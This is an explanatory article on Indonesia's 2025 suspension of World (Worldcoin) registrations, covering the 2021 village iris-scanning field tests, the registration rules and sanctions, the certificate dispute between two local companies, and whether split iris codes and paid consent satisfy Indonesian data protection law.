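# Indonesia's 2025 suspension of World and Worldcoin registrations

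## World in Indonesia from the 2021 field tests to the 2025 launch

On 4 May 2025, Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) suspended the registration certificates for World, a project that scanned Indonesians' irises in exchange for cryptocurrency. The Jakarta Post (2025) traced the decision to public complaints about "suspicious activities" in Bekasi, on the outskirts of Jakarta. On 16 June the ministry decided to maintain the suspension, according to Investortrust's *Sanctions Remain, Indonesia Blocks World App Over Ongoing Privacy Breaches* (2025). World had officially launched in Indonesia in February 2025, but its first scans there date from 2021.

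### What World is

Tools for Humanity, the San Francisco company that develops World, presented the project in October 2021 as Worldcoin and shortened the name in 2024. Its founders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Alex Blania, the company's chief executive in its early years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2021) reported in *Crypto project Worldcoin wants to give you coins* that the project aimed to give every human on Earth a free share of a new cryptocurrency. Such a giveaway is vulnerable to people who use duplicate or fake accounts to claim more than one share.

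The company's solution was the Orb, a metal sphere containing cameras and sensors. When a person looks into it, the Orb photographs their irises, the coloured rings around the pupils. Software converts the image into a string of numbers, called the iris code, and compares it with the codes from earlier sign-ups. If nothing matches, the person is new and receives a World ID. The company chose the iris because, it says, the pattern has enough detail to distinguish everyone, including identical twins.

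A World ID is an online credential meant to show a website that the person behind an account is human and has only one such credential, without revealing their name. Computer scientists call this "proof of personhood". BuzzFeed News, which investigated the project in 2022, saw a confidential company presentation that described it as a new kind of CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The company has since put this use first in its pitch. By the US launch in April 2025, *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return* (Weiss, 2025) described the aim as proving that humans are not AI. The name World now covers the credential, a phone app that doubles as a wallet (World App), a blockchain and the Worldcoin token, WLD.

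The project still pays people partly for idealistic reasons. Altman said in 2021 that he was interested in universal basic income and the global redistribution of wealth, and that World was a way to find out whether technology could deliver them. The payments also have a commercial purpose. A credential that few people hold is of little use to a website, so the project needs many users early, and tokens attract them. In remarks published by BeInCrypto, the project said it had created WLD to "bootstrap adoption", and that businesses relying on the credential would later pay for the service. Blania told BuzzFeed News that the token becomes more useful as more people hold it, and that its price rises with its usefulness. A fifth of the tokens were reserved for staff and investors, which gave them a direct interest in the number of sign-ups.

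### The field tests in West Java

By October 2021 the company had sent about 30 Orbs to countries including Indonesia, Chile, Kenya, Sudan and France. Contractors called "Orb operators" carried the devices, hired their own helpers and earned a commission on each person they enrolled. BuzzFeed News reported that the commission was usually three dollars per person, and that operators had to return the Orb if they enrolled fewer than 500 people a week for two weeks in a row.

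Most of what is known about how this worked in Indonesian villages comes from one investigation, which Guo and Renaldi (2022) published in MIT Technology Review that April. They interviewed more than 35 people in six countries and watched a sign-up session in Indonesia. Their account opens in December 2021 in Gunungguruh, a village in West Java. Iyus Ruswandi, a 35-year-old furniture maker, woke to his mother telling him that a technology company was holding a "social assistance giveaway" at the local Islamic elementary school. Some people in the queue, most of them women, had been there since six in the morning. Village officials handed out numbered tickets. At the front, representatives of Worldcoin Indonesia took down email addresses and phone numbers and pointed an Orb at people's faces.

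Ruswandi asked the representatives which charity was behind the offer and was told only that they were giving out money. He had lost most of his furniture work in the pandemic and had been trading shares and cryptocurrency in his spare time. But many of his neighbours, he said, knew the internet only through the Facebook app that came with their phones, and the representatives first had to set up email accounts for them. He went home, searched online, found nothing useful and concluded that it was a scam. He wondered why, if the company wanted users for a new cryptocurrency, it had started with poor villagers rather than people who already followed the subject.

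Local government was part of the reason the villagers came. Ece Mulyana, the school's headmaster, learned only the evening before that his school would be a scanning site. He felt unable to refuse because the instruction came from Ade Irma, a more senior official in the subdistrict administration who was helping to organise sign-ups in the villages. Mulyana said Irma paid 2,000 rupiah, about 14 US cents, for each successful scan. He guessed that 170 people took part, which would bring the total to 340,000 rupiah, or roughly 24 dollars. Irma's superior, Heni Mulyani, who had approved the events, said the money was for "coffee and cigarettes", a common euphemism for a tip to an official. She added that none of it came from village funds.

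It came from PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara, a company that Muhammad Reza Ichsan had founded with his mother. World's blog had praised Ichsan as a top-performing operator. His mother dealt with local officials, and the company served as the legal entity for World's activities in Indonesia. In 2025 Komdigi found Worldcoin using a registration certificate in the company's name. Ichsan denied paying villages but acknowledged an "operational fund" for people who helped gather the public. Guo and Renaldi wrote that Indonesian law treats such tips to officials as illegal, with few exceptions, and exposes both giver and taker to prosecution.

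Tools for Humanity replied that it had not known of the payments, called them an isolated incident and said it had opened an inquiry. Its spokeswoman, Anastasia Golovina, thought that most or all of the money might have been for ordinary operating expenses, such as using a school or obtaining a permit. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Mulyani's statement that none of it was rent. The headmaster, the official who approved the events and the operator all described money going to people who helped bring in the crowd, though they called it different things. Nothing in the investigation shows that head office knew of the payments.

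Because officials were present and the government was handing out aid parcels during the pandemic, many villagers also thought the scanning was another aid programme. Mulyana recalled having to explain that it was a foreign company's project. Nobody told the villagers that some of the officials were being paid.

Gunungguruh was one of about 20 West Java villages that held events of this kind. BuzzFeed News reported a gathering in rural Indonesia that drew more than 100 people, some of whom brought children. World's representatives also applied to hold a cryptocurrency workshop at an Islamic high school in the province. The student activities coordinator, Muhammad Hilham Zein, supported it on condition that it taught students about the subject and did not encourage them to invest. Guo and Renaldi's reporter watched the staff spend the 45-minute session signing up a dozen or more students.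 They helped the students install the app and register email addresses, then scanned them. At least one student was 15, below the minimum age in World's terms of use. The company also attributed this episode to local operators acting independently.

Most of what people were offered for their scans was WLD, a token that did not yet exist. The standard offer was about 20 dollars' worth, later 25 tokens, sometimes in weekly instalments. Some users could take bitcoin instead until the autumn of 2021, but after that their wallet balances were IOUs. Representatives had told villagers they would return in late January 2022 to hand out money, and that date had passed by the time the investigation appeared in April. The bitcoin had not always been safe either. In mid-2021 an Indonesian businessman got into the wallets of more than 200 people who had been through the Orb and moved their holdings out.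 The company said he had used an early web version of the wallet and that it had seen no similar fraud since replacing it.

Guo and Renaldi concluded that World's representatives had used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than the company admitted, and failed to obtain meaningful informed consent. None of their interviewees had been told plainly that they were test users, or that images of their faces and bodies would be used to train the Orb's software. Golovina said that everyone in the field tests had received full information and given consent, and could withdraw that consent and have their data deleted. According to the company, however, the link to its consent form became available in the app only in late 2021, at least a year after the tests began.

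Blania replied that the reporters were looking at a young company's trial run, "a few people trying to make something work". Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin’s First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects* sharply rejects this defence, arguing that a company that hopes to go from several hundred thousand people to a billion within about a year cannot use its small size as an excuse. Thirty-five interviews are too few to show how often such things happened among the 450,000 people in 24 countries whom the company had scanned by March 2022. The evidence for West Java is stronger because it comes from named witnesses, including the people who ran the events, and from a session that a reporter saw.

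### Three years with little on record

Little is publicly known about World's scanning in Indonesia between the spring of 2022 and the start of 2025. The project ended its test phase on 24 July 2023, when it launched globally and its token went live, and it had registered more than 2.1 million people worldwide by the end of that month, according to Fortune (2023). In September 2023 Indonesia gave Altman its first "golden visa", a long-stay permit for prominent foreigners. The visa was a personal honour and did not signify approval of World.

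Before the launch, Tools for Humanity had also met the communications ministry, then still the Ministry of Communication and Informatics, to discuss AI and digital identity, according to Marketing-Interactive's launch report, *Sam Altman's World expands to Indonesia*. After the suspension, the company described a "constructive and supportive dialogue" with government agencies over the previous year, in a statement that Dhanya (2025) quoted in *Academic Warns of 'Data Colonialism' Risk Behind Worldcoin's Retina Scans*. Neither article includes what officials told the company, so the two show little more than that parts of the government knew of its plans.

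### The official launch and the queues

Tools for Humanity launched World in Indonesia on 11 February 2025 with a press conference and a public discussion held with the Foreign Policy Community of Indonesia. Adrian Ludwig, the company's head of information security, told the audience that World had verified about 10.7 million people in more than 20 countries. Scanning began on 12 February. Wafa Taftazani, who had founded the Indonesian firms Modal Rakyat and UpBanx, ran the local business as general manager.

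The company now offered protection from AI-driven fraud and no longer used the word "test" or talked about social assistance. It said cases of such fraud had risen by 1,550 percent in Indonesia since 2022. Biometric Update's *World expands in Southeast Asia as global proof of personhood push continues* (2025) pointed out that World had issued a nearly identical announcement for the Philippines, with a different fraud statistic. The trade publication also joked that gamblers might bet on which of three new markets, Indonesia, the Philippines or Thailand, would be the first to investigate.

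In March, the Ministry of Investment signed a memorandum of understanding with Tools for Humanity on assembling Orbs in Indonesia, for sale at home and across Southeast Asia. The ministry agreed to help with investment licences and identify incentives, while the company would look for local manufacturing partners and train them, as Da Costa (2025) reported in *Investment ministry, Tools for Humanity to boost digital sector investment*. The deputy investment minister, Todotua Pasaribu, welcomed the plan. About six weeks later, Komdigi, the ministry that registers digital services, suspended World's registration.

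Reports differ on how many places offered scans. Three days after the launch, Raidi (2025), in *Tools for Humanity Launches Technology to Verify ‘Human’ in the Digital Age*, reported ten locations in Jakarta, though the district-by-district list adds up to nine. DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia grapples with the popularity and risks of Sam Altman's Worldcoin* reports "at least 20" hubs opening in February. By May, Komdigi referred to six local operators, with sites in Bekasi, Depok and the Senayan area of Jakarta. An operator can run several sites, so Komdigi's figure need not conflict with the others, but the difference between ten and 20 remains unexplained.

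Photographs of long lines outside scanning kiosks in Jakarta, Depok and Bekasi spread online in the weeks before the suspension. *World ID eye-scanning project highlights digital illiteracy, regulatory lapses* (Suhenda, 2025) describes the people in line as teenagers, pensioners, online taxi drivers and stay-at-home mothers. One busy site was a shophouse in Tarumajaya, in Bekasi Regency. People there and in Depok said they spent the money they received on daily needs, according to VOI's *Maintaining Digital Security Space, People Must Also Be Technology Literacy*. Not everyone came for the money alone. Fajar Cipta, a Jakarta ride-hailing driver who was among the first to line up in February, had been hearing about cryptocurrency for years from YouTube and online influencers.

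Suhenda put the payments at between Rp 100,000 and Rp 800,000 a person, or about 6 to 48 US dollars. Other reports give the same maximum but a minimum of Rp 200,000, 250,000 or 300,000. Many called the payment cash, but the company gave out tokens, which people could then convert into rupiah. Biometric Update put the amount at 55 WLD for each person scanned. Daily changes in the price of WLD may account for some of the variation in the reported payments. The ability to convert the tokens is also the clearest difference from Gunungguruh, where villagers in 2021 received a balance that nobody could spend.

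Komdigi questioned Tools for Humanity on 7 May, three days after the freeze. Alexander Sabar, the ministry's director general for digital space oversight, told reporters on 9 May that the company said it had collected more than 500,000 scans from users in Indonesia since 2021. Raidi (2025), in *World Platform Has Collected 500.000 Retinal Scans From Indonesia*, quoted Sabar as speaking of "retinal scans and retina codes". Officials and journalists used the word "retina" throughout the affair, but the Orb photographs the iris, at the front of the eye, rather than the retina, the tissue at the back.

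The company did not publish a breakdown of the figure by year. World had scanned only 450,000 people in all 24 of its countries by March 2022, so more than 50,000 of the Indonesian scans must have come later, and probably the great majority did. The sites could hardly have done all the rest in the twelve weeks between the launch and the freeze unless they handled about 6,000 people a day. A good deal of scanning therefore probably took place in the three years for which there is almost no public record.

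## The dispute over registration and the two local companies

Komdigi said it issued the order of 4 May 2025 over registration, not iris scanning. The ministry said that one Indonesian company was running World ID without registering, and that Worldcoin was using a certificate held by a different company. How serious this is depends on what a registration certificate proves. Some news reports called the certificate an operating permit, which suggests more scrutiny than the law requires.

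### What registration requires and what it proves

The duty to register comes from Government Regulation 71 (*Peraturan Pemerintah Republik Indonesia Nomor 71 Tahun 2019*), issued in October 2019. It defines an electronic system operator (PSE) as anyone who provides, manages or operates an electronic system, alone or jointly. The regulation covers private operators that already answer to a sector regulator, and those with a website or app that people in Indonesia use for purposes such as trade, financial transactions or messaging. World App, a cryptocurrency wallet, is clearly such an app. Article 6 requires every operator to register before anyone starts using the system.

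A year later Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Informatics, as Komdigi was then called, set out the details in its *Regulation of the Minister of Communication and Informatics Number 5 of 2020* (2020). Operators normally apply through the government's online licensing portal. Under Article 3, they must describe the service and its business model, list the personal data the service processes and say where that data is stored. They must also guarantee the authorities access to their systems and data for supervision and law enforcement. Article 5 requires them to report later changes.

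Foreign companies must also register if people use their service in Indonesia, and under Article 4 they must report the number of Indonesian users and the value of those users' transactions. Tools for Humanity could therefore have registered in its own name, without a local company.

On 4 May the ministry cited Regulation 10 of 2021 alongside Government Regulation 71. Regulation 10 amends Regulation 5 of 2020 by moving the registration deadline, as SIP Law Firm's *Registration of Electronic System Operators in Indonesia* (2021) explains. Operators originally had six months from the date Regulation 5 took effect, and the amendment gave them six months from the start of a new online licensing system. The duties World was accused of breaching are in the original Regulation 5.

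The minister issues a certificate once the application is complete and adds the operator to a public list. AHP's *A New Year, A New Registration Regime for Private Electronic System Operators*, a law firm's guide to the 2020 rules, describes the purpose of registration as creating a database that helps the ministry with supervision and enforcement. According to the guide, operators once needed an information security certificate but now tick a box promising to take the necessary measures. The registration no longer expires after five years.

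A certificate therefore proves that a named operator filed a complete application for a named service. It does not mean that an official has tested the Orb or approved paying people for scans, because the application form contains no assessment of the product. In its review of Regulation 5, *Laporan Hasil Evaluasi Peraturan Perundang-undangan Bidang Komunikasi dan Informasi* (2025), Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs does place registration among the business licences that support a company's activities. Since the certificate records little more than the operator and the service, a wrong name on it is a substantial defect.

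### Which breach leads to which sanction

Article 7 of Regulation 5 treats an operator that never registered more harshly than one that registered improperly. Article 8 separately covers breaches of other bodies' rules.

| Breach | Sanction | How the operator recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to register: Article 7(1)(a) | Access blocking, with no earlier step: Article 7(2) | Meet the registration requirements: Article 7(4) |
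| Failing to report a change, or giving incorrect information: Article 7(1)(b) and (c) | Written warning; temporary suspension if the operator ignores it; access blocking and revocation if the operator does not respond within seven days of suspension: Article 7(3) | Correct the information, or register again after revocation: Article 7(5) and (6) |
| Breaking the rules of another ministry or agency while registered: Article 8(1) | An administrative sanction at that body's request | After access blocking, a recommendation from that body: Article 8(2) |

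Government Regulation 71 gives the minister more discretion. Article 100 lists a written warning, a fine, temporary suspension, access blocking and removal from the register, but sets no order for them. It also applies to breaches of the data protection principles in Article 14, so a correctly registered operator can still face suspension. The minister must coordinate suspensions and blocks with the heads of the other ministries or agencies concerned. Article 101 leaves the procedure to ministerial regulation, which makes the sequence in Regulation 5 relevant again.

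### The ministry's order and the company's reply

Komdigi's Alexander Sabar said in a written statement that a preliminary check had found PT Terang Bulan Abadi had no registration and no certificate. He said the certificate for the Worldcoin service was in the name of PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara. ANTARA (2025), the state news agency, quoted Sabar as calling the failure to register and "abusing the identity of other legal bodies" serious violations. The ministry described the freeze as preventive and said it would summon both companies to explain themselves.

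The purpose of the register best supports the ministry's argument. If a service runs under another company's name, officials who receive a complaint may question the wrong people, and the form may not describe the data practices of the company doing the scanning. The ministry could object to this without proving that anyone had misused an iris image.

World said it had paused its scanning voluntarily. It pointed to a year of dialogue with government agencies, said it believed it had complied with the rules, and promised to correct any shortcomings. That belief is plausible, because the ministry had issued a certificate covering Worldcoin and the application process involved no inspection that might have exposed a mismatch. The talks are weaker support, because a company does not register a service by meeting with agencies or by signing a memorandum, as Tools for Humanity did with the investment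 ministry in March.

The claim of a voluntary pause is harder to assess. The Indonesian National Police's *World App Has Collected Retinal Data Since 2021* (2025), a short report on the force's news site, mentions both the halt in scanning and the freeze without saying that one caused the other. Biometric Update's *Regulator presses TFH for details on World biometric data collection in Indonesia* dates the halt from the suspension. The pause was voluntary only in the narrow sense that freezing a certificate does not switch off an Orb, so the company had to decide to stop. If it had carried on, it would have defied the ministry and risked a block on the app.

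### Whose certificate the ministry froze

Press accounts conflict on this point. Suhenda wrote that the ministry had suspended the certificate of PT Terang Bulan Abadi because the company lacked the required certification. This cannot be right as written, because a company without a certificate has nothing to suspend. Four days earlier, the Jakarta Post's *Govt suspends Sam Altman's biometric identity project over legal concerns* (2025) had referred to certificates "tied to" Worldcoin and World ID, which avoided the contradiction. Infobanknews (2025) likewise described a suspension of the two services' certificate and named PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara as the holder of the certificate Worldcoin used.

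The document was most likely Sandina's, because these accounts name no other certificate holder. A separate certificate for World ID may have existed, but it is unclear who would have held it, since the ministry said Terang Bulan had none.

The relationship between the two companies and Tools for Humanity is also unclear. Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia suspends eye-scanning Worldcoin crypto project* (2025) calls both "local operators". In June, Investortrust described Sandina as the local partner of Tools for Humanity, as did Biometric Update's *World announces expansion in Thailand as Indonesia blocks its services*. Indonesia Sentinel (2025) called Sandina a "local Indonesian affiliate", which can imply shared ownership, but said in the same sentence that Sandina and Tools for Humanity worked in partnership.

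Sandina appears to have been a contractor, since an Orb operator from the 2021 field tests had founded it with his mother and nothing in these reports suggests that Tools for Humanity later bought it. The ministry said that Terang Bulan operated World ID in Indonesia, but the reports do not identify its owner or describe its contract. It may have been one of the six local operators that ran the scanning sites.

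The interpretation of the breach depends on who owned the two companies. If both had belonged to Tools for Humanity, the wrong name on a certificate could have been an error within one corporate group, but if they were independent contractors, one was lending its registration to a service that others ran. The ministry evidently had not settled this when it issued the order, because it put the division of responsibility among the companies on the agenda for its 7 May meeting with Tools for Humanity.

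### Applying the rules to each company

If PT Terang Bulan Abadi was an operator and had not registered, Article 7(2) prescribes immediate access blocking. The company could argue that it only hosted Orbs while Tools for Humanity ran the system. That argument would be difficult because the definition of an operator includes anyone who helps to provide or manage a system, and the definition of a system includes devices that collect information. But Article 2 ties the duty to register to having a website, portal or app, and World App was not obviously Terang Bulan's. The ministry would need to show what the company did beyond staffing a scanning site.

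PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara had registered, so its offence was not failure to register. Article 7 does not list "abusing the identity" of another company as a separate breach, so the conduct has to fit one of the breaches it does list. If Sandina once ran the service and later handed it to someone else, it failed to report a change. If it never really operated the service on the form, the information was incorrect from the start. In both cases, the sanctions under Article 7(3) begin with a written warning, and suspension follows only if the operator ignores it. The accounts of the 4 May order mention no warning.

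The freeze was therefore milder than Article 7 prescribes for Terang Bulan and faster than it prescribes for Sandina. The ministry could argue that Article 100 of Government Regulation 71 allows suspension without a prior warning, and that a temporary freeze was sensible while crowds were queuing to be scanned. This argument is reasonable as policy but less secure legally, because the government left the procedure to the ministry, which wrote a rule that requires a warning first.

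Tools for Humanity had the most to lose from the order, though neither of the ministry's two findings on 4 May concerned the company's own registration. Because it was a foreign operator whose service Indonesians used, Article 4 required it to register unless a local company could properly register as the operator. A certificate in Sandina's name would serve the rule's purpose only if Sandina actually controlled the service.

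Licensing of the token is a separate matter for the Financial Services Authority (OJK), Indonesia's financial regulator. If the OJK had found the token unlicensed, it could have requested a sanction under Article 8, but ANTARA's account of the order mentions no such request. The ministry's case on 4 May concerned the registration of a digital service, and the order is not evidence that the OJK had made such a finding.

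### A "valid" registration, dated 2025

According to the Indonesian National Police, Sabar said on 9 May, five days after the freeze, that World App had obtained a valid registration and was therefore subject to the ministry's supervision. The certificate remained frozen after this statement.

The two positions are compatible if "valid" meant only that the ministry had issued the certificate and had not revoked it, since the ministry could only freeze a certificate that existed. Sabar may instead have meant, more favourably to the company, that the meeting on 7 May had resolved who was behind the service. In that case, Article 7 would no longer justify the freeze, and the ministry would have to rely on data protection. The ministry's remarks that day did shift towards data protection. It said it was now reviewing the privacy policy and the technical risks to users' data, and it promised firm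 action if it found a risk of breaches. The brief report includes too little of Sabar's wording to show which meaning he intended, and in June the ministry again faulted the company on administrative duties.

Sabar also pointed out that Tools for Humanity had been collecting data in Indonesia since 2021 but had registered only in 2025, Biometric Update reported. The company has a partial excuse for its early field tests, because the transitional deadline had not yet passed and, according to AHP, the system for registering foreign operators was not working when the new regime began. However, Government Regulation 71 already required new services to register before their first user, and its one-year grace period was for operators already running when it took effect in October 2019.

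The excuse applies only until 20 July 2022, the final registration deadline the ministry set for private operators. From then until at least the start of 2025, nearly two and a half years, the service appears to have had no registration of its own. An earlier registration by a local company could change that conclusion, but the ministry did not mention one.

The penalty for such a delay is small. Under Article 7, the ministry blocks an unregistered service until it registers, then restores access. Article 100 allows fines, but Regulation 5 does not include them in its own sequence of sanctions. More importantly, the ministry went years without a form on file showing what personal data World collected in Indonesia or where the data went. Late registration also cannot make up for consent that a person did not give in 2021.

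### Cutting off a service without a court

The ministry had used the same regulation against much larger companies. On 30 July 2022 it blocked PayPal, Yahoo, Epic Games, Steam, Dota, Counter Strike, Xandr.com and Origin for failing to register. Two individuals, a media workers' union and the Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI) sued the ministry that November, according to AJI's *Indonesia's Ministry of Communications sued after blocking 8 digital platforms* (2022). The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, then submitted its *Amicus Curiae Brief in Case No. 424/G/TF/2022* (2023).

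The brief argues that a power to block websites restricts freedom of expression and so must come from a law passed by parliament. Regulation 5 was issued by a minister. The brief also finds that the regulation does not explain how registering a company protects anyone's privacy. The closest it comes is Article 3, which requires applicants to give information about data protection. Visitors to the blocked sites saw a notice about "negative content", although the ministry said it had acted over registration.

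On proportionality, the International Commission of Jurists argued that the ministry could have sent written notices or imposed fines before blocking entire platforms. Freelancers lost access to money in their PayPal accounts, and the ministry had to reopen the service temporarily so that people could withdraw it. No judge approved the blocks beforehand. An operator challenging a block had to object to the ministry that ordered it before going to the administrative court, which the commission's brief considered slow and expensive.

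Before the 2022 blocks, the ministry defended registration as a way to protect users' rights, such as privacy, and keep the digital ecosystem accountable. Because Government Regulation 71 expressly calls for a ministerial regulation, the ministry's 2025 review of Regulation 5 concluded that it had used the right legal instrument and that amending it was "less urgent". However, the review criticised the regulation's ban on content that causes public unease as elastic enough to leave people uncertain about the law.

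In October 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government may block internet access during social unrest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, criticised the decision in *Indonesian Court Allows Internet Blocking During Unrest, Tightening Law Enforcement* (2021). The case concerned a provision of the Electronic Information and Transactions Law, which parliament passed, and the court did not decide whether a minister may block a service for failing to register.

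The jurists have the stronger argument on legal form. They objected that parliament had not authorised the sanction, and the ministry's review shows only that one executive regulation authorised another. The government's privacy argument is much stronger in the World case than it was for the 2022 blocks. The ministry struggled to explain how blocking a games store protected users' data, but an operator scanning irises under another company's name presents an obvious risk. The expression argument is also weaker for a scanning booth than for an email service. The absence of a judge matters equally in both cases. If a freeze became a block on the app, WLD holders, like PayPal's customers, could also lose access to their money.

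Enforcement has since become broader and faster. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's digital tightrope between safety and free speech* (2026) describes a compliance system called SAMAN, launched in February 2025 to monitor how platforms remove illegal material, and a March 2026 decree that gives platforms four hours to respond to takedown orders. The ministry also sent registration notices in November 2025 to 25 unregistered private operators, including Cloudflare, OpenAI, Dropbox and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The notices gave these operators a chance to comply before being blocked, which Article 7(2) of the regulation does not require. In February 2026 the ministry restricted logins to Wikimedia's sites, a narrower step than blocking them.

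## The dispute over iris data, payment and consent

Komdigi widened the case from registration to personal data when it met Tools for Humanity on 7 May 2025. According to VOI's *Already Operating Since 2021, World Pockets 500 Thousand Data Cuts* (2025), officials asked about the connection between the company's products and its business, the security of people's iris data, and the company's payments to people who provided it. Biometric Update reports that the meeting also covered children's data, the division of responsibility among World's companies, and the relationship between World ID and Indonesia's national digital ID.

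Biometric Update reported that the technical review Alexander Sabar announced on 9 May could lead to the permanent deletion of the iris data if officials found evidence that storing it put people at risk. The company could therefore lose the data even if it corrected its registration.

Komdigi potentially had two organisations to pursue, depending on when a person's irises were scanned. World's companies told the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025), which was investigating the project's European operations, that the Cayman Islands-based Worldcoin Foundation had been the "controller" since July 2023. A controller decides why and how personal data is used. Tools for Humanity, which Komdigi had summoned, was the controller only for World App and otherwise handled data on the foundation's behalf. During the earlier field tests, however, Tools for Humanity and its German subsidiary had been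 the controllers. Indonesian law places primary liability on the controller and covers foreign organisations whose acts affect Indonesians, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026).

### How an eye becomes a string of numbers

Tools for Humanity said on 5 May that World ID worked "without storing personal or biometric information". VOI's *Tools For Humanity Affirms World Doesn't Save Any User Data* gives the company's description of the process. The Orb computes an iris code, which software converts into several anonymous numbers. Trusted third parties, such as universities, store these numbers in separate databases. The Orb then encrypts the original image and the iris code, sends both to the user's phone and deletes its own copies.

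According to the Bavarian regulator's investigation, a filter turns the iris image into points on a mathematical plane divided into four areas, and the software records each point's area as zeros and ones, which form a code. This deliberately discards detail so that a change in camera angle matters less. Two scans of the same eye can still produce slightly different codes, so the system counts the positions at which two codes differ (the Hamming distance) and treats them as coming from the same iris if the count is small enough.

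A technique called secure multiparty computation makes this comparison possible without keeping any complete code in a database. World splits each stored code into "shares" that look like random numbers and gives them to different organisations. A toy version with a four-digit code shows the principle:

| | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
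| Share at the first organisation | 7 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Share at the second organisation | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

In each column, the two shares add up to the digit of the code, ignoring the tens. The code can't be worked out from either row alone. If the same person returns and the Orb again computes 1011, each organisation adds its own numbers where the new code has a 0 and subtracts them where it has a 1, which gives −19 and −4. These add up to −23, and adding 3, the number of 1s in the new code, gives −20. The last digit is 0, so the codes differ in no positions and World refuses the second sign-up. For a different person whose code is 0100, the sum is 19 + 4 + 1 = 24. The last digit is 4, so the codes differ in four positions. Nobody reassembles the stored code in either comparison.

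### Which design applied to whom

World introduced this system only in May 2024. From July 2023 until then, it stored whole iris codes as plain text in a central database, and the Bavarian regulator reprimanded the foundation for doing so.

The cryptographer Matthew Green reviewed that earlier design in *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, relying largely on the project's documentation and some of its code. Green found fewer red flags than expected. World put no biometric data on its blockchain, and people could claim tokens through a cryptographic proof that did not reveal which credential was theirs. That made it hard to link payments to iris codes. But Tools for Humanity's server stored each iris code with the public part of the person's credential, and perhaps a phone number or email address. Users could also let the project keep their raw iris images, encrypted under a key that Green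 presumed the project held.

The first version of the split system was less dispersed than the company's 2025 description suggests. Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary held one share, and Worldcoin Europe, a subsidiary of the foundation, held the other. Both used Amazon's cloud service and received the complete code during each new sign-up. The universities that Tools for Humanity mentioned in May 2025 must have been part of a later version, which was probably the one used for the people who queued in Jakarta and Bekasi that spring.

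The protection is partial at best for people scanned in 2021. World converted the codes it already held into shares, probably including any left from the Indonesian field tests. But splitting the codes does not protect the images of faces and bodies that the company had collected to train the Orb's software. Villagers could not have received their images on their phones at the time either, since Green's account of the 2023 design says no biometric data was sent to phones. The Bavarian regulator excluded the period before July 2023 from its investigation, so its findings do not show what became of those images.

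### Whether a split code is still personal data

Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law gives people the right to withdraw consent and have their personal data destroyed. These rights cover the shares, the only part of an iris scan that the company said remained outside the user's phone, only if the shares are personal data. The Worldcoin Foundation told the Bavarian regulator that they were not, and that it therefore had no legal duty to delete them. If that argument also held in Indonesia, Indonesians could not use the law to demand their deletion.

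The law defines personal data as data about individuals who, in Chambers' translation, are "identified or can be identified separately or in combination with other information", whether directly or indirectly. It lists biometric data as "specific" personal data, together with health records, genetic data and children's data. A controller that handles specific data may have to assess the risks in advance and appoint a data protection officer, but the law does not set separate rules for using such data.

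The foundation made its strongest case in Bavaria, where it said that it did not link iris codes to names or World IDs and that nobody could reconstruct an iris from a code. It argued that a thief could not match a stolen code to a face without the Orb's infrared cameras and the company's algorithm, which outsiders lacked. It said the system checked only whether someone was a human who had not registered before, without identifying them. After the split, the foundation added, its contracts prohibited anyone from merging the shares, and a hacker would have to break into several organisations at once.

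Suppose a woman signs up in Bekasi on Monday without giving her name and tries again in Depok on Friday. World recognises that she has already signed up and refuses her a second World ID and a second payment. It may not know her name, but it has distinguished her from everyone else in the database and treated her differently because of her body. The Bavarian regulator called this "singling out" and held that it was enough to make both the codes and the shares personal data. In its view, a company cannot build a system to recognise individuals and then claim that the data it uses to do so does not relate to identifiable individuals.

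The regulator also argued that the foundation could identify people by name if it computed iris codes from good photographs on social media. This argument is less convincing, because the foundation disputed that ordinary pictures contain enough detail and the regulator cited no test in which anyone had done this. But the Bekasi example doesn't require a name or a photograph from the internet.

The involvement of universities gives the company a better argument than it had in Bavaria. Both holders of the shares in that case had to follow the foundation's instructions, so the regulator treated them as little different from two databases held by one organisation. It left open whether an independent organisation holding shares on its own authority would change the analysis. A university with a single share and no way to get the others might reasonably argue that it held only random numbers, but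 the project as a whole could not, because it still uses the shares together to recognise people.

The Bavarian regulator was applying the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which does not bind Indonesian officials. But Indonesia largely modelled its law on that regulation, as DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Indonesia* notes, and the two definitions are close. The ministry had the stronger case on this point. Splitting the codes improves security by making a theft less useful, but it does not make the system anonymous. The ministry took the same broad view in June when it extended its order to "hashed" iris data, as Indonesia Sentinel reported.

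### Whether people can consent for money

Under the Personal Data Protection Law, consent must be explicit and cover specific purposes that the controller has explained. Processing children's data requires the consent of a parent or guardian. The law took effect in October 2022 and gave organisations two years to comply, so it was fully in force when World launched in February 2025. The 2021 scans predated the law, but it treats storage as processing, so World still needed a lawful basis for any data from 2021 that it was keeping in 2025.

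Consent is only one of six possible legal bases for processing personal data. In Europe, World relied on consent to scan a person's iris and check for an earlier sign-up. It relied on its "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud to keep the iris code afterwards. The Bavarian regulator rejected the second basis because European law has stricter rules for biometric data used to identify people. Indonesian law also recognises legitimate interest but has no equivalent set of stricter rules, so the company could have made the same argument there with a better chance of success. It would still have had to balance its interest against those of the people it scanned.

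Tools for Humanity denied that the tokens were compensation for verification. It said that claiming them was optional and that they encouraged people to explore the World network, according to Universitas Muhammadiyah Surakarta's *Are Eye Scans Dangerous?* (2025). People could have the scan and decline the tokens, but they could not receive the sign-up tokens without the scan. The difference between an incentive and a payment would have meant little to someone who joined the queue to get up to Rp 800,000.

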